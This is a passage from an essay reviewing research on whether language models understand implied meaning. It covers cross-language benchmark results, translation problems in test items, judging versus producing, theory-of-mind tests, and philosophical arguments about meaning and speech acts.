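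Changing the prompt and settings can affect a model's score as much as changing the test material. Qwen3-8B scored 67% on the English yes-or-no exchanges in PILAPS, compared with 80% in the PragReST study, which used exchanges from the same collection.

### From English to Chinese

Averaged over all the tasks, the eight models scored 67% in English and 64% in Chinese. Cao and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they grouped the models by where they were developed. The models from China (DeepSeek and three Qwen models) scored 67% in English and 71% in Chinese, while the others (Gemini and three Llama models) scored 66% in English and 56% in Chinese.

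The second group's drop comes almost entirely from Llama. The three Llama models lost 11 to 15 points each, while Gemini lost less than one. The pattern persists when the researchers leave out any single model, but that always leaves at least two Llama models. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a model's origin from its family. The mix of languages in training is a more specific explanation, since only about 8% of Llama 3's training text was multilingual.

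Park, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MultiPragEval*, had compared 15 earlier models in four languages. Each language has 240 questions about implicature and 60 in which the speaker means only what the words say. There are five options, so guessing would score 20%. These are some of the scores on the implicature questions, in per cent:

| | English | German | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
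| Claude 3 Opus | 85 | 83 | 87 | 77 |
| GPT-4 | 75 | 73 | 81 | 69 |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 64 | 66 | 55 |
| Solar-10.7B | 59 | 56 | 49 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53 | 40 | 33 | 47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27 | 16 | 48 | 9 |

The best models' scores varied by 10 to 13 points between languages, and the two Llama models' scores varied by 21 and 39. Weaker models had particular trouble with questions where the right answer was "None of the above". Claude 3 Haiku got 64% of these questions right in English but only 9% in Korean and 8% in Chinese. It may have been able to recognize a plausible interpretation in those languages but not to rule out four bad ones.

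Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Mistral Large all did best in Korean, although they had probably trained on far more English. The researchers wrote the questions in Korean and then translated them, and 120 came from an earlier Korean test that the models might have seen. The translations may also have made some questions harder. No people took the test, so we can't tell whether a lower score in Chinese came from the model or from the translated questions.

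### What translation can change

In one of the original Korean questions, a visitor asks why there are so many tangerines in the kitchen, and the host replies that his uncle lives on Jeju. Koreans know the island for its tangerines, so the host is implying that his uncle sent them. A word-for-word English version would lose the implicature for anyone who had never heard of Jeju. The translators therefore used oranges and Florida in English, and raisins and Xinjiang in Chinese.

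The German version uses wine, and the host replies that his uncle runs a winery in Freiburg. This hint is much more obvious, because the reader no longer needs to know what the place is famous for. The literal distractor, that the uncle lives in Freiburg, also no longer repeats what the host said. A model could therefore do better on this question in German than in Korean without being any better at understanding implied meaning in German.

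*From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) describes many such problems in adapting two tests into Slovene. SloPragEval has 300 questions from MultiPragEval, and SloPragMega has 105 questions on metaphor, irony and humour from the same collection as the PILAPS scenarios. Translation students produced the first versions, and Brglez and Vintar revised them. Some of the English questions in MultiPragEval were so unclear that the translators had to consult the versions in other languages to understand them.

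Jokes were the hardest to translate. In one, a famous French mime has died, and the doctor's punchline is "He went quietly." The Slovene word for "quietly" doesn't have the same double meaning, so a literal translation would leave the correct answer no funnier than the distractors. In the Slovene version, a circus has dismissed two clowns for suspected theft, and a journalist asks whether there was any trouble. The answer is that they left "without a circus", which also means without a fuss.

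Changing an item's wording in translation can also change its correct answer. In one English item, Mark's mother says that his new girlfriend is "100% polyester", and the correct answer is that the girlfriend's behaviour was not very natural. In the Slovene version, she says that the girlfriend is "playing blind mice", and the correct answer is that her behaviour was not entirely sincere. She is criticizing the girlfriend in both versions, but someone stiff and nervous could be unnatural without being insincere, so the English answer would have been wrong for the Slovene item.

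Even a small change of setting can matter. In another English item, Emily lives in the Middle East and spends a holiday at a forest resort in the United States. When a friend asks how she liked it, she says, "It was so green." One answer option is that she found the holiday unsatisfactory, and another is "None of the above". Someone used to a desert might well mean the remark as praise, which would make "None of the above" right. But if the colour is the best thing she can say about her holiday, she may have been disappointed. In the Slovene version, she lives in a city and stays in a cabin in the woods. Brglez and Vintar wanted to keep the intended meaning, but moving her out of the Middle East removes one reason to read her remark as praise.

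Native speakers can show whether an adapted question still works. Fifty-seven volunteers each answered 50 of the SloPragEval questions, so every question had at least six human answers. These are the accuracies with Slovene prompts:

| | Implicature, average of four maxims | Literal remarks | All five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
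| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| GaMS-27B | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 14B | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

GPT-5 came close to the human average. Native speakers and GPT-5 both scored only 67% on remarks that break the maxim of manner, such as vague or long-winded ones. Since a third of the native speakers' answers differed from the answer key, the key may be wrong. On remarks that give too much or too little information, people scored 81% and GPT-5 scored 66%, which is better evidence of a weakness in GPT-5. GaMS, a model with extra training in Slovene, did worse than Gemma 3, but its developers built it on the older Gemma 2 and consider it undertrained.

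Brglez and Vintar observe that GPT-5's average in Slovene is about the same as GPT-4's in Korean on the original test, and suggest that pragmatic understanding may not have improved dramatically. But the Slovene average includes literal remarks, unlike the Korean one. Without them, GPT-5 scores 78% in Slovene, slightly below GPT-4's 81% in Korean. Neither comparison is good evidence of how much models have improved, because the languages and translations differ too.

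GPT-5 scored 99% on SloPragMega, but Brglez and Vintar warn that it may have seen the English originals and that many items are still close enough to them for a model to work through English. Gemini's near-perfect results on the PILAPS scenarios come from adaptations of the same collection. These results show that strong models can handle these familiar stories in Slovene and Chinese. SloPragEval is better evidence that GPT-5's ability carries over to another language, and the Chinese television scenes are better evidence that Gemini 3.5 Flash's does. The Llama results show that a smaller or less multilingual model may not do nearly as well outside English.

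### Judging a reply and producing one

So far, the models have only had to choose an interpretation. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested whether models that can judge language can also produce it. They gave 14 models three tasks, each with a judging and a producing version of the same items:

- **False presuppositions.** A question such as "How old is the current king of France?" takes for granted something untrue. A good reply rejects the assumption. The judge sees the question, the false assumption and a reply, and decides whether the reply accepts the assumption, rejects it or leaves this unclear.
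- **Articles and quantifiers.** A speaker who knows that there is only one sun should say "the sun", because "a sun" suggests that there are others. The model either chooses between two words, such as "the" and "a", or judges whether a finished sentence is appropriate.
- **Deduction.** The model either fills in a colour to make a conclusion follow from some statements, or judges whether a finished conclusion follows.

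The first two tasks are in German and the third is in English. The table shows some of the results:

| Task | Model | Judging | Producing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions, invented scenarios | Mistral-7B | 33% | 2% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 16% |
| | GPT-4o | 78% | 84% |
| False presuppositions, false claims | Mistral-7B | 38% | 10% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 21% |
| | GPT-4o | 63% | 38% |
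| Articles and quantifiers | Qwen3-14B | 98% | 42% |
| | GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| | GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |
| Deduction | GPT-4o | 47% | 50% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 41% | 69% |
| | GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |

Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models are better at judging than at producing. The tests on articles and quantifiers support this best, because guessing would score 50% on both judging and producing. Qwen3-14B almost always recognized an inappropriate sentence but chose the right word less than half the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were better at producing than at judging, so the newest models in the study don't fit the conclusion.

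The comparison is less fair in the other tasks. Mistral-7B scored 33% at judging false presuppositions, which is what guessing among the three labels would score, so its 31-point advantage over producing doesn't show any skill at judging. The judge is also told which assumption is false, while the model that replies has to identify it without help. In the deduction task, guessing between true and false would score 50%, and only GPT-5 judged more than 56% correctly. Several models also lost marks for answering in the wrong format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% at judging conclusions because the scoring program could read only about 5% of its answers.

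The researchers then asked whether a model that judges a particular item correctly is more likely to produce the right answer to it. They calculated

difference = P(produces correctly | judges correctly) − P(produces correctly | judges incorrectly)

A difference near zero means the judgement predicts nothing. For GPT-4o, the difference was 94 percentage points on the invented scenarios and 56 on the false claims, so the two abilities seem closely linked. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was about −17 on both. On articles and quantifiers, the difference was negative for most models, including GPT-4o at −36. Taken at face value, this would mean that GPT-4o was worse at producing a word when it could judge the sentence correctly.

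A simpler explanation is that many models tend to write "a" whatever the context but are good at spotting where "the" belongs, as Sieker and Zarrieß found. Suppose a model gets 50 items that need "the" and 50 that need "a". It judges all 50 "the" items correctly but writes the right word in only 10 of them, and it judges 40 of the "a" items correctly but writes the right word in all 50. It therefore writes the right word in 50 of the 90 items it judged correctly (56%) and in all 10 of those it misjudged. The difference is −44 points, although within each group the judgement has no bearing on what the model writes. Comparing items that need the same word would avoid this.

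GPT-4o's large positive differences require similar caution. If the model is judging its own earlier replies, it could label every reply a rejection of the false assumption and be right exactly when the reply did reject it. Its accuracy at judging would then appear perfectly linked to its success at rejecting false assumptions, even if it had no skill at judging.

The study still supports a practical warning that a model's score as a judge is a poor guide to what it will write, particularly for the smaller open models. But two of the three tasks required only one word. The third, on false presuppositions, used full replies, but only from Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, because the researchers relied on replies that people had already labelled in earlier studies. GPT-5's and Claude's perfect scores show that they can choose between "the" and "a", but not whether they would correct a user's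 false assumption.

### Giving clues that people understand

A game offers a more demanding test, because the player has to think of something to say and another player's guess shows whether it worked. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the party game Wavelength. The speaker sees a target number on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and gives a short clue. The listener then guesses the number. For a target of 70, one person's clue was "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.

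The researchers collected clues and guesses from 708 people for 100 targets and tested models including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. As listeners, the largest models came close to human accuracy, and the guesses of the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. The models' guesses varied less than people's, so they did not reflect how much people disagree about a clue.

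To improve the models' clues, Qiu and colleagues used a version of the rational speech act model. A language model suggests 32 clues, and the program weights each one by how likely a listener would be to guess the target from it:

P(clue | target) ∝ P(speaker suggests clue | target) × P(listener guesses target | clue)

Suppose the model suggests "refrigerator" with a probability of 0.6 and "early winter" with a probability of 0.4. A listener would guess 70 with a probability of 0.1 after "refrigerator" and 0.3 after "early winter". The products are 0.06 and 0.12, so the program chooses "early winter" two times out of three.

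The table shows how far guesses were from the target, on average, with clues from Qwen3-32B and from people. Lower is better.

| Source of the clues | Qwen3-32B guesses | Llama 3 70B guesses | People guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, answering directly | 14.4 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Model, reasoning first | 12.3 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| Model, answering directly, with weighting | 7.7 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Model, reasoning first, with weighting | 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
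| People | 9.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

Qwen's own best clues beat people's clues when Qwen was the guesser, but people's clues were clearly better when people guessed. A researcher who used only the model as a listener would have reported that Qwen communicated better than people. In one example with human guessers, the scale ran from "short" to "long" and the target was 60. People guessed 84 from Qwen's direct clue, "jeans", and 20 from "poem", the clue it gave with reasoning. The human clue, "Hollywood movie", led them to 59.

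The human clues had an advantage because the researchers used other people's guesses to pick the best of several for each target. The weighted model clues were also selected, but by a language model. Qwen3-32B is the only model whose clues the researchers tested on people, so the results support the claim that the large models of early 2025 interpret clues nearly as well as people do, but not that they give clues nearly as well.

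### Using what the conversation shows

Chatbots also need to use what they have inferred when they write a reply. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests this with 3,672 conversations about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price. In one, a user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac.com, a French shop, and later asks about the temperature in a picture. A model that has worked out where the user lives should answer in Celsius rather than Fahrenheit, which it should use for an American.

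In a separate question, the researchers asked the models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, which country the user came from. With one clue in the conversation, the best model in each family got about 80% right, and with two it was almost always right. Accuracy on the units rose much more slowly with more clues. The models could often identify that the user was French and which units the French use, but didn't combine the two facts.

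When the prompt told the models to infer the user's background before answering, the gap largely closed for the biggest models but not for the small ones. The instruction tells the models to do something a considerate speaker does unprompted, but the improvement shows that the biggest models had the necessary information. The replies were only a number and a unit, which makes them easy to mark but leaves out most of what makes a reply suitable for a particular listener.

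In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (November 2026), models wrote the next turn of a conversation, and a rater compared these turns in pairs for pragmatic quality. With reasoning, a Gemini Flash model won 61% of its 70 comparisons against the same model without it, counting each tie as half a win. That difference was not statistically significant, and reasoning had helped the model much more in classifying dialect features. A small GPT model easily beat both versions, but it also wrote the longest turns, and the rater may simply have preferred longer replies.

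## Would a high score show that a model understands speakers?

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly on a test full of exchanges like the one about the picnic. People might take this score as support for any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What else must be true for a high score to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers these items correctly | Its answers, over several runs | The key is right, and the scoring program reads the answers correctly |
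| It has an ability that extends to new cases | New items, changed contexts, real dialogue, other languages | The items fairly represent those cases, and no shortcut solves them |
| It represents what speakers intend | Answers that change when only the speaker's knowledge or goals change; activations that carry this information and affect the reply | Only a system that keeps track of intentions could answer this way |
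| It takes part in communication itself | What it does in conversation, such as standing by or correcting what it has told someone | Some theory of what makes something a speaker is right, and the model satisfies it |

Researchers sometimes skip these extra premises. *AwarenessBench* (2026) has 240 multiple-choice questions on pragmatics, on which guessing would score 30.6%. It describes sensitivity to irony, indirect speech acts and the like as a sign of "genuine social awareness", which goes well beyond answering the items. Even the weakest claim needs care here, because *AwarenessBench* kept the test hard by dropping every question that three older models had all answered correctly. Good models tend to "fail" questions with a wrong answer key, so this filter is more likely to keep a faulty question than a sound one.

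### One ability or several?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers presenting language-model benchmarks. Of these, 78% defined what they were measuring, but only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part of an ability separately if it has several parts.

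Researchers disagree about which abilities make up pragmatic competence. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) classes implicature, presupposition, indirect speech acts and politeness as pragmatics, but reference and coherence as semantics. KoBALT counts reference as part of pragmatics, and Cao and colleagues include coherence. Two "pragmatics" scores can therefore be averages over different sets of abilities.

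Psychologists also check whether scores rise and fall together with scores on tests of the same ability, and less closely with scores on tests of other abilities. The results from Cao and colleagues allow a rough check of this kind. These are the percentages of their purpose-written English items that each model answered correctly:

| | Indirect speech | Deceit | Maxims | Irony | Metaphor | Humour |
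|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 93 | 85 | 80 | 90 | 93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 90 | 73 | 77 | 85 | 73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 | 90 | 75 | 65 | 78 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85 | 65 | 57 | 52 | 77 | 57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80 | 72 | 52 | 49 | 67 | 45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75 | 78 | 43 | 53 | 65 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88 | 78 | 63 | 51 | 45 | 23 |

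The last two models both average 58%, but Llama 3.2 3B scores 20 points higher than the other on maxims and 20 points lower on metaphor. It also beats Qwen3-32B on indirect speech but does hardly better than chance on humour, so the average is a poor guide to what models like these can do.

A few strong models can make separate abilities look like one. When the eight models are ranked on each phenomenon, the average correlation between the rankings is about 0.8, which might suggest a single ability. The rankings for humour and metaphor are identical. Those for indirect speech and irony agree least, with a correlation of 0.54, which falls to zero without Gemini and DeepSeek, the two models that do well on everything. The humour and metaphor rankings still match exactly without them. These figures are very uncertain because there are so few models and only 20 to 25 items per phenomenon.

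People's scores follow a different pattern from the models'. *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use* reports on 776 people who each spent about eight hours on tests of non-literal language. Their scores formed three groups, based on social conventions, knowledge of how the world works, and intonation. Differences in general intelligence did not explain these groups. Irony and indirect requests both depend on social conventions, according to MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters*, but they are the pair that agrees least across the eight models. A written test also leaves out intonation, so even a perfect score would cover only part of what these researchers call pragmatic ability.

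Models differ from each other in ways that people don't, most obviously in size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 tasks, mostly of general reasoning. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 across models, and 0.48 after Kearns removed the differences that model size could predict. At first, a single factor seemed to explain 72% of the tasks' shared variation. When Kearns allowed for scores levelling off near chance and near 100%, that factor split into three main ones, explaining about 41%, 37% and 14%. Pragmatics tests may behave differently, but these results show the risk of inferring one general ability from correlated scores.

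Koo and colleagues' Korean study of indirect speech acts reports a correlation of 0.73 between indirect acts and implicature, but the columns of its table seem to be mislabelled. For every model, the column headed "manner" is within 0.3 points of the average of the four columns before it, so it is probably the overall implicature score. That score correlates at 0.59 with indirect acts and 0.16 with direct ones. Implicature is still more closely correlated with indirect acts than with direct ones, but the link is weaker than the published figure suggests.

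The links between abilities may also change as a model learns. In the small models that Askari and colleagues tested, scores on different maxims were more closely related when the models had seen less text. So there may be no single answer to whether pragmatic competence is one ability in language models.

Tests of models could copy a method from research on people. *If you catch my drift* presents an implicature test that uses simple language and control items to keep vocabulary and grammar from affecting the scores. In the picnic example, a control might have B reply, "No, I have an exam." A model that failed this item would have a problem with reading or with the answer format, so its failure on the original item would reveal little about implicature.

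### When a wrong answer is misleading

A low score can mislead as easily as a high one. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with people on several tests of reasoning about other minds. GPT-4, which they tested in April 2023, did better than people at recognizing irony and interpreting hints. It did much worse on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realizing it.

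In one of these stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the answer marked correct is no. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but it typically answered the key question by saying that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew, which is strictly true.

The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, found several interpretations equally plausible, or found the right one but been unwilling to commit to it. To find out, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

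But a model that always answered "didn't know" would also get a perfect score, because that was the right answer to every story. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, knowledge, or neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the story, as people's did. It said it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers about the neutral version, compared with 6 for the ignorance version and 17 for the knowledge version.

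Llama 2 70B had outscored people on the original faux pas test. With the new stories, it did not clearly distinguish a speaker who seemed to know from one who might or might not. The original test had therefore made GPT-4 look worse than it was and Llama 2 look better.

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution came from training to stop it making things up, but they couldn't test this. The likelihood question shows that GPT-4 could work out what Lisa probably knew when asked to choose, but not that it would use the inference unprompted, for example to reassure Jill that Lisa meant no harm. The results are also for a model that is more than three years old. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* covers six newer model families and cites the findings, but it doesn't replicate them because it tests judgements of gratitude.

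GPT-4o's results on irony are similarly hard to interpret. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that the model did worse than people when given ordinary prompts but matched them when the prompt drew on a theory such as Grice's. The theory may have helped GPT-4o use an ability it already had, or it may just have indicated that the literal answer was wrong.

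### What a speaker has to intend

Whether a model represents intentions, or has any of its own, depends partly on what it is for a speaker to mean something. Grice had proposed an answer before he wrote about implicature. When B says, "I have an exam," B means that B is not coming if B intends:

1. that A should come to believe that B is not coming;
2. that A should recognize this intention;
3. that A should believe it at least partly because of recognizing the intention.

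Suppose B instead leaves an exam timetable where A will find it, hoping that A will draw the right conclusion without suspecting that B planned it. B has the first intention but not the second, and so hasn't told A anything. If B openly hands A an official letter saying that B must be in the exam hall all day, the third condition may fail, because A can work out from the letter alone that B isn't coming, whatever B intends.

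In Grice's analysis, B must have an intention about what A will believe and why, and A must recognize that intention. Most of the tests put the model in A's position, or that of someone overhearing the conversation. When a chatbot writes, "I'll remind you tomorrow," it is in B's position, and a score for interpreting other people's remarks doesn't show that it can fill that role. Sieker and Zarrieß found that performance can differ even between the narrower skills of judging and producing language.

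A model might also do well in A's position without representing intentions. *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind*, a study of autistic children, describes theories that sort pragmatic inferences by how much they require thinking about other minds. Some inferences may not require it at all. A hearer who had only learned that "some" usually excludes "all" would get most questions about B's exams right, but would go wrong when C, who has seen B leave only two exams, says that B has finished some of them.

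The best items for testing whether a model represents intentions keep the words the same and change what the speaker knows or wants. Strachan and colleagues' three versions come close, since they vary whether the speaker seems to know. Kwon's experiments found information about what a sender wanted inside small models, and changing a related internal pattern altered the replies. This counts as a representation of intention only if carrying the right information and guiding behaviour are enough to make an internal state a representation. Many philosophers would add that it must be able to be wrong. Even then, knowing that someone wants praise for a birdhouse is simpler than recognizing that they intend you to recognize what they want.

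### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning. Their argument has a Gricean starting point:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and the intentions that people use them to communicate.
2. To understand an expression is to work out the intention behind it.
3. These intentions are about things outside language.
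4. Text on its own contains the expressions but not the intentions or the things.
5. So a system that learns only to predict text has no way to learn the relation.

Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages the small talk, but when the other islander describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can offer only vague praise because it doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are. When a bear attacks and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't help. Its earlier replies made sense only because she assumed that whoever wrote them meant something.

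Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which responded, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would do much better. Their paper argued that the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many replies, because people keep having new things to communicate. Models that answer new questions well are evidence against this, because they show that a system can generalize from text instead of memorizing it. But better answers don't refute the definition of meaning in the first step. Bender and Koller could still hold that the model has learned only a useful reflection of meaning and that its readers supply the rest.

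Their argument also covers less than people often assume. They allow that photographs, or labels stating how two texts are related, could supply some of what plain text lacks. Developers now train many models on images, and most chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. A rating is some evidence of what a person wanted, though a model might learn from it only which wordings people like. So the argument applies most directly to base models trained only on text, though even that text includes labelled examples.

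Other philosophers reject the first step. Reto Gubelmann argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024) that connecting symbols to the world is a problem for language models only on questionable theories of meaning. Inferentialists explain meaning through the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and Sambrotta applies their view to language models in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026). On such a view, a model shows understanding if it infers that B isn't coming, drops the inference when B adds "but I'll come afterwards", and can explain both steps. It doesn't also have to connect its words to the world.

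Bender and Koller anticipate a version of this reply. They accept that meaning has to do with use, but by "use" they mean people conveying intentions to each other in the real world, not how words are distributed in a collection of text. An inferentialist can agree that the distribution isn't enough and still think that a chatbot answering questions and defending its answers is using language in the relevant sense. The two sides then disagree about whether something with no intentions of its own can take part in the practice.

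### Can a model promise anything?

In *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts Are beyond Them (For Now)* (2024), Gubelmann argues that current models can't perform speech acts. His reasons are that using language is normally a way of acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous beings have intentions. He thinks that current models are not autonomous but that future ones might be. He therefore denies that current models are full users of language, although he disagrees with Bender and Koller about grounding. In Grice's terms, the speaker's intention is missing, so a model could recognize every refusal in a test and still be unable to refuse an invitation.

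*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. A speaker in Grice's sense needs intentions about the hearer's mind. The paper argues that understanding minds requires understanding causes, such as how a remark changes what someone believes, and that language models can't learn causal relations. This last premise is partly empirical. If a model could reliably predict how unfamiliar changes to a situation would alter what people believed, the argument would be much weaker, unless its defenders could show that the model did so without understanding causes.

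Frankish (2023), in *What are Large Language Models Doing?*, finds it implausible both that models perform speech acts and that they don't. Treating a model as if it had beliefs and desires is a good way to predict what it will write. Some philosophers think that having beliefs and desires is little more than being predictable in this way, so they need little further argument to conclude that a system that behaves flexibly is really communicating. Gubelmann thinks successful prediction wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't make a system autonomous.

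The question also has practical consequences. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether an emailed promise, order or job offer is real if a model may have written it. Austin held that an insincere promise is still a promise, so promising may not require a sincere intention. But other people can hold an insincere person to a promise, and it is much less clear whom a customer can hold to a chatbot's "I'll refund you tomorrow".

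*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr, 2025) argues that treating the chatbot as someone else's proxy doesn't solve this problem and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't really speak, or people need a broader idea of responsibility. A company could still commit to honouring whatever its chatbot offers, which would protect the customer without settling whether the chatbot had promised anything.

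### Changing the theory

Gvoždiak (2026), in *Pragmatics beyond Humans*, argues that research on language models relies too heavily on theories designed for people, and recommends probabilistic ones such as the rational speech act model. These theories suit systems that work with probabilities. But the speaker in the rational speech act model still chooses words for their effect on a listener's beliefs, which is a simplified form of Grice's first intention. Using the model makes calculation easier, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot has such aims.

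Gvoždiak's other two criticisms apply more directly to the tests. Researchers often generalize from particular models to AI in general and from particular languages to language in general, and they replace human participants with models without asking how people talk differently to machines. A test built from conversations between people can't show whether a model understands what people say to chatbots, which may be blunter or leave out different things.

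He also distinguishes the text a model can process from the context two people share. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that pragmatic performance will improve as models gain memory, images and tools that add context. This is plausible when the model lacks a fact, such as the date of B's exam. But A and B also rely on each knowing what the other knows. A model with a record of every earlier conversation could still misjudge which parts the user remembers or expects the model to bring up.

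Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that the debate treats separate questions about meaning and agency as one. Separating them makes several of the positions easier to combine. A model could be very good at working out what people mean and yet be unable to commit itself to anything. A high score would then be good evidence that the model understands what people mean, but almost no evidence about whether it can make commitments.

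### What a better test could settle

Better tests could largely settle whether a model's ability extends to new cases, because everyone in the debate can agree on what counts as a new case. They could also narrow the dispute about intentions. Researchers could give a model many sets of stories in which the speaker's words stay the same and only the speaker's knowledge, aims or beliefs about the hearer change. In one version of the picnic story, B could wrongly believe that A already knows the exam is in the morning and the picnic in the afternoon, so "I have an exam" might mean that B will be late. If a model followed such changes across unfamiliar situations, and its answers depended on internal states that tracked them, it would be hard to explain the model as a collection of word associations.

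In their octopus argument, Bender and Koller predict that a system that has learned only from text will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Researchers could check this in a similar way, by training a model without images, ratings or labelled examples and giving it practical problems unlike any in its training text. If it kept succeeding, Bender and Koller would have to give up the prediction, although they could keep their definition of meaning. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might be too small.

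No set of test items could decide whether meaning requires intentions or whether only autonomous beings can have intentions. Gubelmann and an inferentialist could predict the same responses from a model to every test item and in every conversation, and still disagree about whether it had ever told anyone anything. They disagree about which features of human communication are essential to it, and a model's scores can't settle that unless both sides first agree on what the scores are evidence of.
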